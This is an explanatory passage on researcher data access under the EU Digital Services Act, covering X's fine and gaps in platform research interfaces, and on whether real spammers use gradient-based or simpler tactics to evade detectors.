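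Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data from very large platforms. Article 40(12) covers public data, such as posts, likes and shares. Article 40(4) covers internal data and requires approval from a national regulator. According to the European Commission (2025), applicants for internal data must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or measures to reduce them, and publish their results free of charge.

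In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, including €40 million for failures in researcher access. According to Bekavac and Palmieri's summary of the decision, X interpreted eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications poorly, limited the amount and duration of access, and prohibited researchers from collecting public data independently.

X has since promised to correct this. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) says that eligible researchers will get free access to public data and faster decisions. X's terms will also no longer forbid them to scrape public data (collect it automatically from web pages). The Commission accepted the plan on 16 July 2026, giving X six months to carry it out and then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged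 the plan insufficient, partly because of the proposed audit.

Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X has promised only to remove its contractual ban on scraping, so it could still use technical barriers to block it. They also found serious omissions in the research interfaces of other platforms. Instagram's minimum follower counts excluded 49% of the posts that their test accounts had seen during two election campaigns. Within weeks, 18–23% of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, often because they had broken the platform's rules.

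Missing posts are a particular problem for spam research. Suppose spammers publish 1,000 posts and the platform removes 800 within a week. A researcher who then downloads and correctly labels the remaining posts will find the 200 that the detector missed. But without the other 800, the researcher cannot calculate the false negative rate, which was 20%.

The interfaces also leave out data, including moderation labels and signs that a platform has reduced a post's reach. TikTok's research interface, for example, provides 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a user's browser. A researcher who tested altered posts would need the moderation data to tell whether a platform had detected them.

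The route to internal data could be more useful. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée* reports that participants at a November meeting in Paris heard that this route covers the results of platforms' algorithmic tests. If a platform has tested its spam detector against attacks, a researcher might be able to request the results. The request would have to concern a systemic risk, such as organised manipulation of elections, and a nuisance advertisement might not qualify.

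Few researchers had tried this route by 19 May 2026, when the European Commission had counted 49 applications across all platforms and subjects. Even approved researchers depend on data that the platforms select and supply. A Commission official at the Paris meeting acknowledged this as a reason to compare several sources. Access to records also does not give researchers permission to send test posts to a detector, so it would help them measure past errors more than try new attacks.

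### Whether spammers compute their attacks

Much of the research on other detectors uses gradients, which give the rate at which a detector's score changes with each feature. For the invented detector with the score 2 × URL ratio + 1.5 × mention ratio − reputation, the gradient is (2, 1.5, −1). An attacker who knows the gradient can see that reducing the share of posts with links lowers the score fastest. A spammer who needs the links can reduce mentions instead.

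Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that abundant evidence from practice suggests attackers use simple tactics. Their team included researchers from Meta and Norton, which deal with such attacks directly. For intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeats their observation that there is no concrete evidence that real attackers use gradients. It considers blind changes, which require neither knowledge of the detector nor test queries, more practical.

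The known behaviour of spammers fits this view. They bought followers, reworded tweets with ready-made tools and moved phone numbers into images. Scott and Jahangir describe a more recent example from Meta's risk assessment, based on evidence from the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita. In early 2025, advertisers used almost 60 fraudulent pages to buy more than 570 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which received nearly a million views. Almost half of the advertisements ran for four hours or less to avoid detection, a tactic that required knowing only that detection takes time.

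Still, as with the early Twitter spammers, outsiders see a changed post or account but not how the spammer chose the change. The evidence also excludes successful attacks that nobody notices.

Attacks that don't use gradients can still require computation. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes an attacker who randomly changes a file, keeps the version that works best and repeats the process. A spammer could do the same with a message, using a language model to reword it. Unlike changing a message without testing the result, this requires feedback from the detector or a surrogate.

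The benefit of optimising an attack depends on the detector. In Wang and Gong's test on Twitter links, an optimised attack was roughly twice as successful as one based on a simple rule, but one of the Weibo detectors failed almost completely against workers who knew nothing about its weights.

A calculated attack is useful as a severe test of a detector, even if no spammer uses it, but it is a poor substitute for testing low-effort tactics against a detector in use. This caution applies to the many studies on intrusion detection, because *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* concludes that most defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit there relative to their drawbacks.
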